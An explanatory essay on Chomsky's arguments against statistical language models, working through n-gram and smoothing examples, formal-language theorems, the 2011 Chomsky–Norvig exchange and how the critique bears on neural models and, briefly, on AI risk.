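# Chomsky's critique of statistical language models, from the Norvig exchange to ChatGPT, and its bearing on AI risk

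## What is a statistical language model, and why did Chomsky think it could not explain grammar?

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose work in the 1950s remade the study of grammar, has argued ever since that statistics over strings of words cannot explain what people know when they know a language. He repeated the argument at an MIT symposium in 2011, and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered him at length. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published an essay that applied the same critique to ChatGPT. By then the dispute mattered outside linguistics. People who think advanced AI is dangerous usually argue that systems able to pursue aims across many fields could cause a catastrophe if those aims are wrong and people cannot correct them. This argument assumes capable systems, so anyone who thinks Chomsky proved language models to be a dead end has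 a reason to worry less. Whether that reason is a good one depends on which of three claims he proved, if any: that language models do not explain human language, that they do not understand it, or that they will not become very capable. His arguments from the 1950s and 1960s concern the first.

### From letter counts to transformers

A *language model* assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. The simplest kind is based on counts like those the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov made in 1913. He took 20,000 successive letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, marked each one as a vowel or a consonant, and tallied which followed which. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) reproduces his figures. Vowels made up 43.2% of all the letters, but 66.3% of those after a consonant and only 12.8% of those after a vowel,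 so knowing one letter helps a good deal in guessing the next.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did the same with English words in 1948. A model of this type, called a *Markov model* or *n-gram model*, uses only a fixed, small number of preceding words. A *bigram* model (n = 2) uses pairs of neighbouring words. Such a model can generate text by picking a word, looking up what tends to follow it, and picking again. Shannon's word pairs gave "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". In 1950, two psychologists using runs of five words got "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". The imitation improves as the context grows, and some people in the 1950s hoped that enough context would turn it into a theory of grammar.

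The probability of a whole sentence is a product with one factor per word:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

This equation is exact and holds for any language model. A bigram model approximates it by replacing the full history in each factor with the single preceding word. Suppose the training text consists of three sentences, *the dog sleeps*, *the dog barks* and *the cat sleeps*. All three begin with *the*, so *the* has probability 1 in first position. *Dog* follows *the* in two cases out of three, and *sleeps* follows *dog* in one case out of two. The model therefore gives *the dog sleeps* a probability of 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

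Researchers compare language models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so that lower is better. For a text of n words,

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 \ldots w_n)^{-1/n}$$

The sentence above has a perplexity of (1/3)^(−1/3), or about 1.44: on average the model faced the uncertainty of an even choice among 1.44 words. A model that gave all five words of this little vocabulary equal probability at every step would score exactly 5. (The 1.44 flatters the model, because the sentence was in its training text. Researchers normally measure perplexity on text that the model has not trained on.)

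With a real vocabulary, the table of probabilities is enormous. In his 2011 reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig calculates its size for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a context of two words. There are 100,000 × 100,000 possible contexts, each with 100,000 possible next words, so the table needs 10^15 entries. A corpus of a trillion words contains about 10^12 three-word sequences, so at least 99.9% of the table would be empty. Most of Chomsky's early arguments, and most of the replies, are about what to do with the empty entries.

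A *neural language model* computes its probabilities instead of storing them in a table. It turns the preceding words into lists of numbers, passes these through layers of arithmetic with adjustable settings (the *parameters*), and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training consists of showing the network a stretch of text, comparing its output with the actual next word, and adjusting all the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) describes two main designs. Recurrent networks take in one word at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier words. They capture far more than n-grams do, but their mathematics biases them towards connections between nearby words. *Transformers*, introduced in 2017, process the whole stretch in parallel and do not have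 that bias. Today's chatbots are transformers further trained to follow instructions.

Hao also explains how a word predictor came to be used as a general tool. If a text ends with "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:", the most likely continuation is a correct Italian translation, so a model that predicts well enough must translate the sentence.

### Grammar as Chomsky defined it

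Chomsky's 1956 paper *Three Models for the Description of Language* defines a grammar as a device that produces all the strings that are sentences of a language and no others. The linguist has a finite corpus, but the set of sentences is infinite, so the grammar has to generalize from the corpus to sentences outside it. In Chomsky's example, English speakers accept *John ate a sandwich* and reject *Sandwich a ate John*. Even if a large corpus contains neither string, a good theory must lead from that corpus to a grammar that produces the first and not the second.

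The paper gives a small example of such a grammar. One rule replaces *Sentence* with *Noun Phrase + Verb Phrase*, and another replaces *Verb Phrase* with *Verb + Noun Phrase*. *Noun Phrase* can then be replaced with *the man* or *the book*, and *Verb* with *took*. These rules produce four sentences and show which words group together in each. One is *the book took the man*, which makes little sense but is grammatical. If another rule lets a sentence occur inside a sentence, a finite list of rules can produce infinitely many sentences. *Generative grammar* is Chomsky's programme of stating explicit rules of this kind that produce all and only the sentences of a language, together with their structures.

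Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, supplied the terms linguists have used in this argument since. *Competence* is a speaker's knowledge of their language, and *performance* is how they use it, including false starts, slips, distraction and the limits of memory. A generative grammar describes competence. It "generates" a sentence only in the sense that its rules assign the sentence a structure. Chomsky complained that people kept misreading the term as a claim about how speakers produce or understand sentences in real time. In his view, the subject matter of linguistics is competence, and what people say and write is only evidence about it.

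The grammar of English leaves out whatever English shares with every other human language. *Universal grammar*, the theory of the inborn human capacity for language, covers those shared features. In Chomsky's view, that capacity limits which languages a child can acquire.

The text used to train a language model is a large sample of performance. So when Chomsky denied that a statistical model could explain grammar, he was partly saying that it described the wrong thing. But he also argued that no such model could even describe the sentences correctly. Those arguments are more precise, and people have been able to check them.

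### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

The best known of them compares *colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words backwards, *furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. In the 1956 version, Chomsky observed that an English speaker reads the first string aloud with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second like a list, with a falling tone on each word. Only the first is grammatical. Yet he thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in it had ever occurred together. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he concluded that any statistical model would rule out both strings on identical grounds, as equally "remote" from English. Lee, in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, a survey of the field as it stood in 2001, reads this as an argument from lack of data: both strings have a count of zero in any sample, so a method that relies on counts cannot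 tell them apart.

It took more than forty years for someone to publish the obvious test. Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, used a bigram model with one addition, a hidden layer of 16 word classes:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} P(w_i \mid c)\,P(c \mid w_{i-1})$$

The previous word determines a probability for each of the 16 classes, and each class determines a probability for every possible next word. No one defines the classes in advance. Training starts with arbitrary classes and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the training text, in this case newspaper text. A full table of word pairs for a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10^10 cells, while the class model needs only about 3.2 million numbers, so each number is estimated from far more data. *Colorless* may never have appeared before *green* in a newspaper, but words with a similar distribution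 have appeared before words distributed like *green*, and the model uses those pairs to estimate the probability of this one. Pereira's model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal.

Norvig repeated the experiment on books from 1800 to 1954 that Google had scanned, because the sentence was famous by the time of the first test and might have appeared in the newspapers. The books all predated the sentence. His model was cruder, using only word counts and a correction for zeros, with no word classes. It still gave the grammatical string about 10,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. Norvig also found that every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence had occurred in print, so the assumption of 1956 was wrong.

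That refutes "equally remote", but not a broader, less quoted claim from the same paper. Chomsky said that if all strings of a given length were sorted by how closely they approximate the statistics of English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list. This could still be true even if a model ranks one pair correctly. Norvig notes that a statistical model assigns both of Chomsky's strings a far lower probability than *effective green products sell well*. He counts this in the model's favour, since a grammar that only classifies strings as grammatical or ungrammatical cannot represent the difference. A follower of Chomsky can object that a low probability may come from bad form, odd meaning or rare words, and the number alone doesn't show which.

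*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Chomsky, argues that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was always about the independence of form from meaning, with probability a side issue. Every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence is nonsense, yet it has the same structure as "Fluffy orange cats sleep peacefully". The paper also criticises the similar sentences that ChatGPT produced at Piantadosi's request, because they copied Chomsky's template and the model did not seem to distinguish rare sentences from meaningless ones. A few prompts to a chatbot of early 2023 are weak evidence about language models in general, but the distinction between rare and meaningless sentences is sound.

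One way round the problem is to compare the probabilities of two sentences instead of looking for a boundary on the scale. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one point, one grammatical and one not, such as *the keys to the cabinet are on the table* and *the keys to the cabinet is on the table*. Because their meaning and vocabulary are nearly the same, the effects of both on probability mostly cancel, and any remaining difference is evidence about grammar. Whether probability could also be the foundation for a theory of grammar remains in dispute. Lau, Clark and Lappin explored that idea in 2017, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied to them in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*.

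In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) had volunteers learn an artificial grammar. The volunteers then recognised grammatical sequences whose word pairs had never occurred in the training material, which Chomsky thought counting could not do. They cannot have been relying on pair frequencies, but Pereira's model shows that some other statistical process could still underlie their ability.

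### Agreement at a distance

The next argument is mathematical and, within its scope, correct. Norvig illustrates it with *I never, ever, ever fiddle around* and *she never, ever, ever fiddles around*. A speaker can add any number of *ever*s, and the verb must still agree with the subject. If a Markov model predicts each word from only the previous ten, then after ten *ever*s the subject is outside that window, and the model has no basis for choosing between *fiddle* and *fiddles*. A model with a longer window fails in the same way when there are more *ever*s.

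This argument rules out Markov chains over words, but not every machine with limited memory, as Chomsky himself pointed out in 1956. A *finite-state machine* moves among a fixed number of internal states and produces a word at each move. In one such machine, *I* leads to one state and *she* to another, and each state loops back to itself on *ever*. The only way out of the first state is *fiddle*, and the only way out of the second is *fiddles*. The machine can handle any number of *ever*s because its state records which subject was used, however many words have followed.

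Chomsky used nested dependencies to show that finite-state machines could not handle English grammar either. English has the pairs *if … then* and *either … or*, and one can sit inside the other: *either if the dog barks then the cat hides, or the baby wakes*. The pair that opens last has to close first, so the closing words come in the reverse order of the opening ones. Because each opening word can be *if* or *either*, there are 2^m ways to start a sentence with m of them in a row, and each requires its own sequence of closing words.

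Suppose that a machine with fewer than 2^m states produced exactly the grammatical sentences. There are more openings than states, so at least two different openings must lead to the same state (the pigeonhole principle). What the machine can do next depends only on its state, so it can produce the same endings after both openings. But different openings need different endings. If *either if* and *if either* lead to the same state, the machine that produces the good sentence above will also produce *if either the dog barks then the cat hides, or the baby wakes*, which is not English. Three opening words require at least 8 states, and twenty require more than a million. English grammar sets no maximum on the number of these opening words, so no finite number of states is enough.

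Two rewriting rules, *Sentence → if Sentence then Sentence* and *Sentence → either Sentence or Sentence*, cover this nesting at every depth. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, a 1956 MIT progress report, gives the general theorem that phrase-structure rules can describe every language that a finite-state machine can, and some that it cannot.

One objection is that nobody says sentences with twenty nested *if*s. Chomsky considered setting a maximum sentence length. He granted that a finite-state grammar would then be possible, since even a list of sentences would count as one, but it would be too complicated to be of much use. He and Miller also conceded in 1963 that human memory is limited and that people fail on deep nesting, just as a finite machine must. The theorem therefore concerns competence, meaning the kind of rule that describes the language most simply. It does not imply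 that a finite machine must do worse than a person, since a person is also a finite machine by the same standard.

Norvig accepts the proof but denies that it applies to probabilistic models in general, because probabilities can attach to rewriting rules as easily as to word pairs. Suppose that in Chomsky's toy grammar, *Noun Phrase* becomes *the man* with probability 0.6 and *the book* with probability 0.4, and every other rule applies with certainty. *The man took the book* then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and *book the took man the* has a probability of 0. Linguists call this a *probabilistic context-free grammar*. Such a grammar is a full statistical language model, and it can nest phrases without limit. Norvig argues convincingly that any yes-or-no grammar amounts to a probabilistic one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so rules with probabilities can express anything that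 rules without them can.

### The probability of a new sentence

In 1969 Chomsky went further and wrote that "the notion of 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one", on any known interpretation of the term. According to Norvig, Chomsky's main reason was that a sentence nobody has ever said must have a probability of zero, even though people say new sentences all the time.

*The cat barks* does not occur in the three-sentence corpus. *The* comes first with probability 1 and *cat* follows *the* one time in three, but *barks* never follows *cat*, so the sentence gets a probability of 1 × 1/3 × 0 = 0. The reversal, *barks cat the*, also gets 0. This is a small version of the argument about colorless green ideas, because one new string is grammatical and the other is not, yet raw counts give them the same probability. The three sentences that did occur get 1/3 each, which leaves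 no probability for any others.

*Smoothing* takes some probability from the events in the corpus and spreads it over those that are missing. The simplest recipe is add-one smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, which is the correction that Norvig used in his test. Pretend that every possible pair occurred once more than it did:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{count}(x\,y) + 1}{\text{count}(x) + V}$$

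Here V is the size of the vocabulary, which is five words, and count(x) is the number of times anything followed x. The start of a sentence also counts as a context. *The* opened all three sentences, so its probability in first position is now (3 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 1/2. The probability of *cat* after *the* is (1 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 1/4. *Barks* never followed *cat*, so its probability there is (0 + 1)/(1 + 5) = 1/6. The new sentence *the cat barks* therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/48.

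In the reversed string, *barks cat the*, the probability of *barks* in first position is 1/8, of *cat* after *barks* 1/5, and of *the* after *cat* 1/6, so the whole string has probability 1/240. Neither string has ever occurred, but both have nonzero probability, and the grammatical one is five times as likely.

Add-one smoothing is crude. In this example it cuts the combined probability of the corpus's three sentences from 100% to about 15% and spreads the rest over 122 other three-word strings, most of them gibberish. Pereira points out that a better method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was published in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*. He compares raw counting to drawing a curve that bends to pass through every data point, which fits the sample perfectly but predicts the next observation badly.

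So the objection of 1969 fails as it stands, but Hao makes a good case that it was never mainly about smoothing. Chomsky's opponent in that paper was the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose account of learning, as Chomsky read it, did not explain how anyone gets from the sentences they have heard to the ones they have not. On such an account, a language could contain only the sentences a person had already heard. Hao takes the real claim to be that a probability model is useless *without a theory of induction*, and adds that modern modellers agree, because every working language model contains one. Add-one smoothing assumes that all missing pairs are equally likely, while Pereira's classes assume that words fall into a few groups whose members are used in similar ways. Researchers call whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data its *inductive bias*.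 On this reading, Chomsky was asking what inductive bias a child has. Smoothing does not answer that question, but it does show that the question makes sense for statistical learners too.

### A billion parameters in a childhood

Norvig quotes, without giving a source, the remark that nobody can seriously suppose a child learns 10^9 parameters in a childhood of 10^8 seconds. It comes from a 1963 chapter by Miller and Chomsky, which also explains the reasoning behind it. Their example is the sentence "The people who called and wanted to rent your house ... are from California", with six words omitted here. The verb *are*, the seventeenth word of the full sentence, agrees with *people*, the second. A Markov model therefore needs at least the previous 15 words to choose the right verb form. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^15 = 10^45 possible contexts of that length.

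They then make the estimate as generous to the other side as they can. They suppose that the child learns sequences of categories, such as noun and verb, rather than words, and that only about four categories can follow at any point. That leaves 4^15 contexts, or roughly 10^9. To learn that many parameters in a childhood of 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, the child would have to learn ten a second, awake and asleep. The child would also have to meet each context several times to get a reliable estimate.

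This objection seems decisive against learning a Markov table by tallying, and Norvig does not defend Markov models as accounts of human language. He answers that nobody proposes to learn the parameters one at a time. A sensible procedure uses smoothing to set vast numbers of them close to zero at once, then revises the important ones as evidence comes in. He adds that adults clearly know an enormous number of small facts about their language, for example that an important football match is *the big game* and not *the large game*, and that the brain must store these somehow.

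Miller and Chomsky counted parameters as separate facts that each need their own evidence, so their calculation is even weaker when applied to neural networks. In a network, every parameter contributes to many predictions and each training example adjusts all the parameters together, so what the network learns about agreement from one sentence affects its output on others. More generally, Pereira uses statistical learning theory to argue that the difficulty of a learning problem depends on how many distinctions a class of models can draw among the data, which need not match the number of parameters. Large models still train on far more text than any child hears, but experiments can address this concern about data.

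### Gold's theorem and Horning's

The last of the early arguments rests on a theorem that E. M. Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner that hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. It hears only grammatical sentences, and nobody tells it which strings are ungrammatical, but it knows in advance which family of languages the unknown one belongs to. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again.

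A small family of languages shows how this can fail. One language contains *good*, *very good*, *very very good* and so on without end. Each of the others has a limit, such as at most one *very*, at most two or at most three. A malicious teacher presents sentences with up to three *very*s until the learner settles on "at most three", then adds a fourth, waits for the learner to settle again, and carries on. If the language has no limit, a learner that always settles on the largest number so far will keep changing its guess forever. A learner that at some point guesses "no limit" will be wrong if the limit is the largest number it has heard, and no further sentence can correct the mistake, because every sentence it hears is consistent with the guess. So no strategy works for the whole family. Context-free grammars, which use phrase-structure rules like those in Chomsky's example, can produce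 all of these languages, so learners cannot identify context-free languages in general under Gold's conditions.

According to Norvig, Chomsky and others took this to mean that children could not learn a language without an inborn language organ. In 1969 J. J. Horning proved a result that points the other way. If sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, so that each appears with a fixed frequency, a learner can identify the grammar to within any chosen margin of error.

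Because the teacher now draws sentences at random and can't withhold them at will, as Gold's teacher could, the absence of a kind of sentence is evidence. Suppose the "no limit" hypothesis implies that 1% of sentences contain more than three *very*s. If the learner hears 500 sentences and none of them does, the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis is 0.99^500, which is under 1%. The learner can then drop the hypothesis without ever being told that something is not a sentence.

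Horning's theorem shows that Gold's does not prove grammar must be inborn, but it tells us less about children because it assumes unlimited data. Pereira notes that results of this type rely on a built-in preference for simpler grammars and did not at the time offer a way to calculate how many sentences a learner needs. He adds that finding the best grammar can take an impossible amount of computation even when the data contain the answer. Norvig, following the philosopher Kent Johnson, holds that Gold's task has nothing in common with what children do, because no child has to get every sentence right for ever. That seems correct, and the objection applies nearly as well to Horning's idealised learner. Neither theorem settles how much inborn structure a child needs to learn a language from what it hears in a few years. This is the subject of the *poverty of the stimulus* argument, according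 to which children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules, so part of their knowledge must be inborn.

### What carries over to neural networks

People still cite these results against chatbots. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentators on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman" and set it out in four steps: (1) language is a generative system that builds sentences from structured representations; (2) language models, like Markov models before them, are statistical models trained on surface strings; (3) Chomsky established in 1957 that surface statistics are not sufficient to characterise such a system; (4) therefore, language models do not model language.

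Futrell and Mahowald object to the last step of the argument, because a system that learns from strings need not represent only strings, just as people who learn to speak from sounds come to know more than patterns of sound. Probabilistic context-free grammars are both statistical and hierarchical, and theoretical work shows that neural networks can in principle implement rich generative systems. Futrell and Mahowald write that citing the failures of Markov models against these systems is like citing the Wright brothers' flights to show that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. They quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who still defend the argument and call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse external strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that all of these premises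 could be true and the conclusion still false.

They are right on the technical points. The objections about the equal remoteness of both "colorless" strings, the zero probability of new sentences and the billion parameters all concern models that keep a separate count for each context, which neural networks don't do. A model with a fixed window of a few words cannot track agreement across an unlimited stretch of *ever*s. A transformer's window is also finite, but it is now longer than any sentence anyone would utter. The theorem about nested dependencies does apply to any physical computer with a fixed amount of memory, but it applies equally to brains, so it cannot distinguish people from machines. Gold's theorem covers every learner, human or machine, that hears only grammatical sentences from a hostile teacher.

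Two of Chomsky's points do apply to neural models. First, probability is still not grammaticality. A network trained on text learns what people are likely to write, so the probabilities it assigns depend on topic, plausibility and word frequency as well as grammar. Second, the question about induction remains open in a new form. A transformer plainly generalises beyond its training text, but through an inductive bias that its designers did not write down as rules and that may or may not resemble a child's. Futrell and Mahowald say that whether a given network has acquired hierarchical structure is an empirical question. They also grant that language models have not matched linguistic theory at explaining human language, and explanation was the standard Chomsky used in 2011.

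## What did Chomsky and Norvig disagree about in 2011?

Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about what counts as success in a science of language. Neither denied that statistical models were useful. Chomsky held that a model can predict text accurately and still teach us nothing about language. Norvig replied that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that Chomsky's own theories were too neat to fit the facts.

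### Swarming bees and an office window

The exchange began at a symposium on brains, minds and machines held for MIT's 150th anniversary. The opening panel was scheduled for the evening of 3 May 2011. The psychologist Steven Pinker moderated it, and the speakers included Chomsky and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Near the end, Pinker asked both men why researchers in AI and cognitive science were relying more and more on probabilities learned from huge amounts of experience, when probabilities had played little part in the classic work, including generative grammar. He invited Chomsky to say what this trend amounted to. Time ran out before Minsky could reply.

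InfiniteMIT's transcript, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, has Chomsky's full answer. He said there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the successes he knew of combined statistics with some known property of language. His example was how children find the words in a stream of speech. In 1955 he had assumed they could do it by tracking how predictable each sound is. The next sound is fairly easy to guess in the middle of a word but much harder at the end, so a sharp drop in predictability should mark a boundary. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It does much better if the learner also assumes that a word has a peak of pitch or stress, and better still if the learner uses the intonation of whole phrases. Chomsky said this kind of work made sense to him.

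He then turned to work that applies sophisticated statistics with no concern for the structure of language. He said it succeeds only in a sense that he believed was new in the history of science, because it "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He gave the example of biologists who study how bees communicate. They set up contrived experiments, such as getting bees to fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. If someone filmed swarming bees for long enough and fed the tapes into a statistical program, it would predict the next swarm better than the biologists could, but they would not care, because predicting swarms is not their aim. He said that, similarly, a program given enough film of what happens outside his office window would predict the next few moments better than anyone in the physics department, where people study idealised cases such as balls rolling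 down frictionless planes.

Norvig quotes this answer in his essay but omits the part about word boundaries. He skips from "a lot of failures" to the new notion of success without marking the cut. A reader who knows only the essay will think that Chomsky had nothing good to say about statistics in linguistics.

The omission may have an innocent origin. Norvig first worked from a press report, MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), and added the transcript later. The passage of the report that he used appears in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, a post by the phonetician Mark Liberman on a linguistics blog. According to the report, Chomsky derided researchers who mimic behaviour without trying to understand its meaning. The report doesn't mention word boundaries in that passage either. (Barbara Partee, another linguist on the panel, told Liberman she was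 fairly sure that Norvig had been in the audience.)

### Five claims and five answers

Norvig attributes five claims to Chomsky and answers each one:

1. *Statistical language models have had engineering success, but that is irrelevant to science.* Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the only measure of science. He still counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.
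2. *Modelling linguistic facts accurately is butterfly collecting, and what matters is the underlying principles.* Norvig answers that science needs both facts and theories, and that scientists have historically spent most of their effort on gathering facts.
3. *Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight.* Norvig concedes that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting each one. But people can learn from where the model succeeds and fails, and from how its performance changes with more data.
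4. *Even an accurate simulation works in the wrong way, because people turn a meaning into a tree structure and the tree into words, without any probabilities.* Norvig grants that Markov models cannot cover all of language, and says the same of tree structures without probabilities. A listener gets a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant, which is a problem about probability from the start.
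5. *Mathematicians have proved that statistical models cannot learn language, so language must be innate.* Norvig rejects the proof, which is Gold's theorem, but accepts that humans have some innate ability to learn language. He adds that nobody knows whether this ability is specific to language.

These are Norvig's current answers, but he has revised the essay several times. In a copy of his page printed in early 2019, he wrote that Chomsky was wrong to "push the needle so far towards theory over facts", a complaint he has since removed. He also called it "much more likely" that children learn language by something like statistical inference, whereas he now says only that they could. The 2019 wording also differs from that of 2011. On 5 June 2011, a commenter on Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, Liberman's second post on the dispute, noticed that Norvig had already softened "a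 Mystic" to "perhaps a bit of a Mystic".

Liberman, who took courses from Chomsky as an undergraduate and graduate student, judged Norvig's reading "mostly accurate". The first two claims are certainly Chomsky's, and Norvig quotes him making the butterfly comparison. The other three fit what he said in 2011 less well. He did not complain that the models were hard to read, and he did not reject probabilities altogether, since he had just praised a method that uses them. He did not mention Gold either, although he did say in his opening talk that children could not learn certain facts about grammar by association, conditioning or induction. He argued this from example sentences, not from a theorem.

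Norvig is least fair about competence. He describes it as what Chomsky "imagines that they should do", as if it were a code of good usage rather than knowledge that speakers already have. He also says that Chomsky puts the facts of language use out of bounds, because *Aspects* treats them as evidence rather than as the subject matter of linguistics. Norvig writes that he can't imagine Laplace saying the same about observations of the planets. But a physicist could say that those observations are evidence and that the subject matter is the laws by which planets move.

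The word "Mystic" rests on a passage where Chomsky rephrases Plato's idea that we remember knowledge from an earlier life. In Chomsky's version, the knowledge is part of our biological endowment, which is a claim about genes. In Norvig's defense, Chomsky has enjoyed provoking people with Plato's version. Liberman recalls a 1965 lecture at which Chomsky called Plato's theory the only empirically adequate account of human learning to date. When the philosopher Hilary Putnam protested that he surely wasn't proposing reincarnation as a scientific hypothesis, Chomsky replied that it was better than anything psychologists had come up with since.

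### Was this notion of success new?

Norvig tested the historical claim by looking through the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the Nobel Prizes of 2010. He picked one abstract at random, about a better electrode for light-emitting devices, and found mostly measurements. He judged that all of the items were more about "accurately modeling the world" than about "providing insight". He admitted that this judgement was ill-defined and that he might be biased, and he invited readers to repeat the exercise.

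A reader who does will probably get a lower figure. One of the papers on Norvig's list traces the dark form of the British peppered moth to a single recent mutation, which is a clear case of explaining why something happened. Norvig's test also doesn't match Chomsky's claim. Chomsky was objecting to statistics on raw recordings of whatever happens to occur, whereas the electrode paper reports measurements on a device built for the purpose. Norvig showed that scientists care about accuracy, which Chomsky had not denied.

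Liberman's reply is better because he takes up Chomsky's example of research on bees. He separates two arguments that Chomsky conflates. The first, about the goals of science, is that explanation matters more than prediction. The second, about methods, is that contrived experiments are better than observations of things in their natural state. Liberman accepts that explanation is the main motive of science and that scientists often have to abstract from messy detail. But he knew something about bee research, and it did not match Chomsky's description.

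Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1973, took up the subject because a distinguished colleague had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch had watched bees among bright flowers and did not believe it. His student Martin Lindauer published a record of one bee's entire 25-day life, including the time it spent on each task. In 2005 other researchers glued small radar transponders to bees and tracked where 17 of them flew after watching another bee's dance. Liberman suspects that these scientists would have been delighted to have tracks of thousands or millions of bees. They collected observations to test explanations, and a shortage of data held them back.

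A commenter on Liberman's post raised another counterexample, from astronomy. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's large collection of observations, and Newton explained them decades later. So Chomsky's historical claim is too strong, because scientists have long found regularities in large bodies of data before anyone could explain them. But they have seldom considered the work finished at that point, and if Chomsky was complaining about people who do, the history does not refute him.

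### Two cultures of modelling

Norvig thinks the underlying disagreement is one that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. People in the *data modelling* culture assume that nature works by some fairly simple process and use data to estimate the numbers in it. For example, they might assume that one quantity rises in a straight line with another, then estimate the slope. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group. People in the *algorithmic modelling* culture look for any function, however complicated, that predicts new data well, such as a neural network. They don't expect nature's process to be simple or their model to resemble it.

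Breiman argued for the second culture. If the assumed straight line is wrong, the statistician's conclusions describe the line and not nature. Norvig illustrates this danger with a remark by an engineer on the Viking missions, who said his job was to land on the model of Mars that the geologists had given him. Breiman also argued that for complex problems, many different models often fit the data about equally well.

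Norvig says Chomsky objects most to algorithmic modelling, because it describes what happens without explaining why. This is partly right, but data modellers also fit their models to observed behaviour, which Chomsky does not want to do either. In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview published in *The Atlantic* the following year (Katz, 2012), he imagines a forecaster who starts with sensible assumptions, such as that tomorrow's weather here will be like yesterday's in Cleveland and that the sun's position matters, and then corrects them against results. Anyone could understand that model, but Chomsky rejects it because a meteorologist wants to know how the weather works. So he belongs to neither of Breiman's cultures, and making models easier to interpret would not by itself have satisfied him.

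Norvig also shows that a model can be statistical and still give insight. His example is the ideal gas law,

$$P = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

which gives the pressure P of a gas from the number of molecules N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k. The law ignores the path of every single molecule. Physicists derive it by treating the molecules statistically, and it explains the pressure as well as predicting it. This disposes of any general opposition between statistics and understanding, though it helps Norvig less with language models, since the gas law has one constant and a derivation from first principles.

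### "I before E except after C"

The spelling rule "I before E except after C" gives Norvig a small test of a neat theory against data. He counted how often certain letter sequences occur in words drawn from a trillion words of English text:

| Letters | Share of words containing them |
|---|---|
| *ie*, anywhere | 0.0177 |
| *ei*, anywhere | 0.0046 |
| *cie* | 0.0014 |
| *cei* | 0.0005 |
| *ie* after any other letter | 0.0163 |
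| *ei* after any other letter | 0.0041 |

(Norvig's page gives the fifth figure as 0.163, but his own sum needs 0.0163, which is also what remains when you take *cie* from the total for *ie*.)

The short rule, "I before E", is right whenever a word has *ie*:

$$\frac{0.0177}{0.0177 + 0.0046}$$

Norvig gives this as 79.3%. The full rule is right when a word has *cei*, or has *ie* after some other letter:

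$$\frac{0.0005 + 0.0163}{0.0005 + 0.0163 + 0.0014 + 0.0041} = 75.3\%$$

The exception "except after *c*" makes the "*i* before *e*" rule less accurate, because *ie* is still almost three times as common as *ei* after *c*, in words such as *science*, *society*, *ancient* and *species*.

Simple counting corrected a rule that generations of schoolchildren had memorized, but the counts do not explain why the exception fails. Norvig remarks that a bigger table, covering every four-letter sequence, could be ten times as accurate without giving any concise insight into spelling. He says that insight would take a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. The problem with the rule is largely that it ignores sound. Many teachers teach it only for the sound "ee", which excludes words like *science*, *society* and *ancient*, and with them most of Norvig's counterexamples.

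### Dropped pronouns

Norvig argues against neat theories with an example from linguistics, the *pro-drop parameter*, which comes from a 1981 book by Chomsky. A Spanish speaker can leave out the pronoun *yo* and say *tengo hambre*, literally "have hunger", while an English speaker says *I'm hungry*. Chomsky proposed that a single switch, set to true for Spanish and false for English, accounts for this difference, and that a small set of such switches would account for the differences among all languages.

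But English speakers also drop pronouns. Norvig gives examples from a comedian's impression of George H. W. Bush ("Not gonna do it. Wouldn't be prudent"), the novelist Evelyn Waugh ("Thinks he can outsmart us, does he?") and the everyday question people ask their dogs ("Go for a walk?"). He concludes that linguists should not put a model's simplicity above its accuracy.

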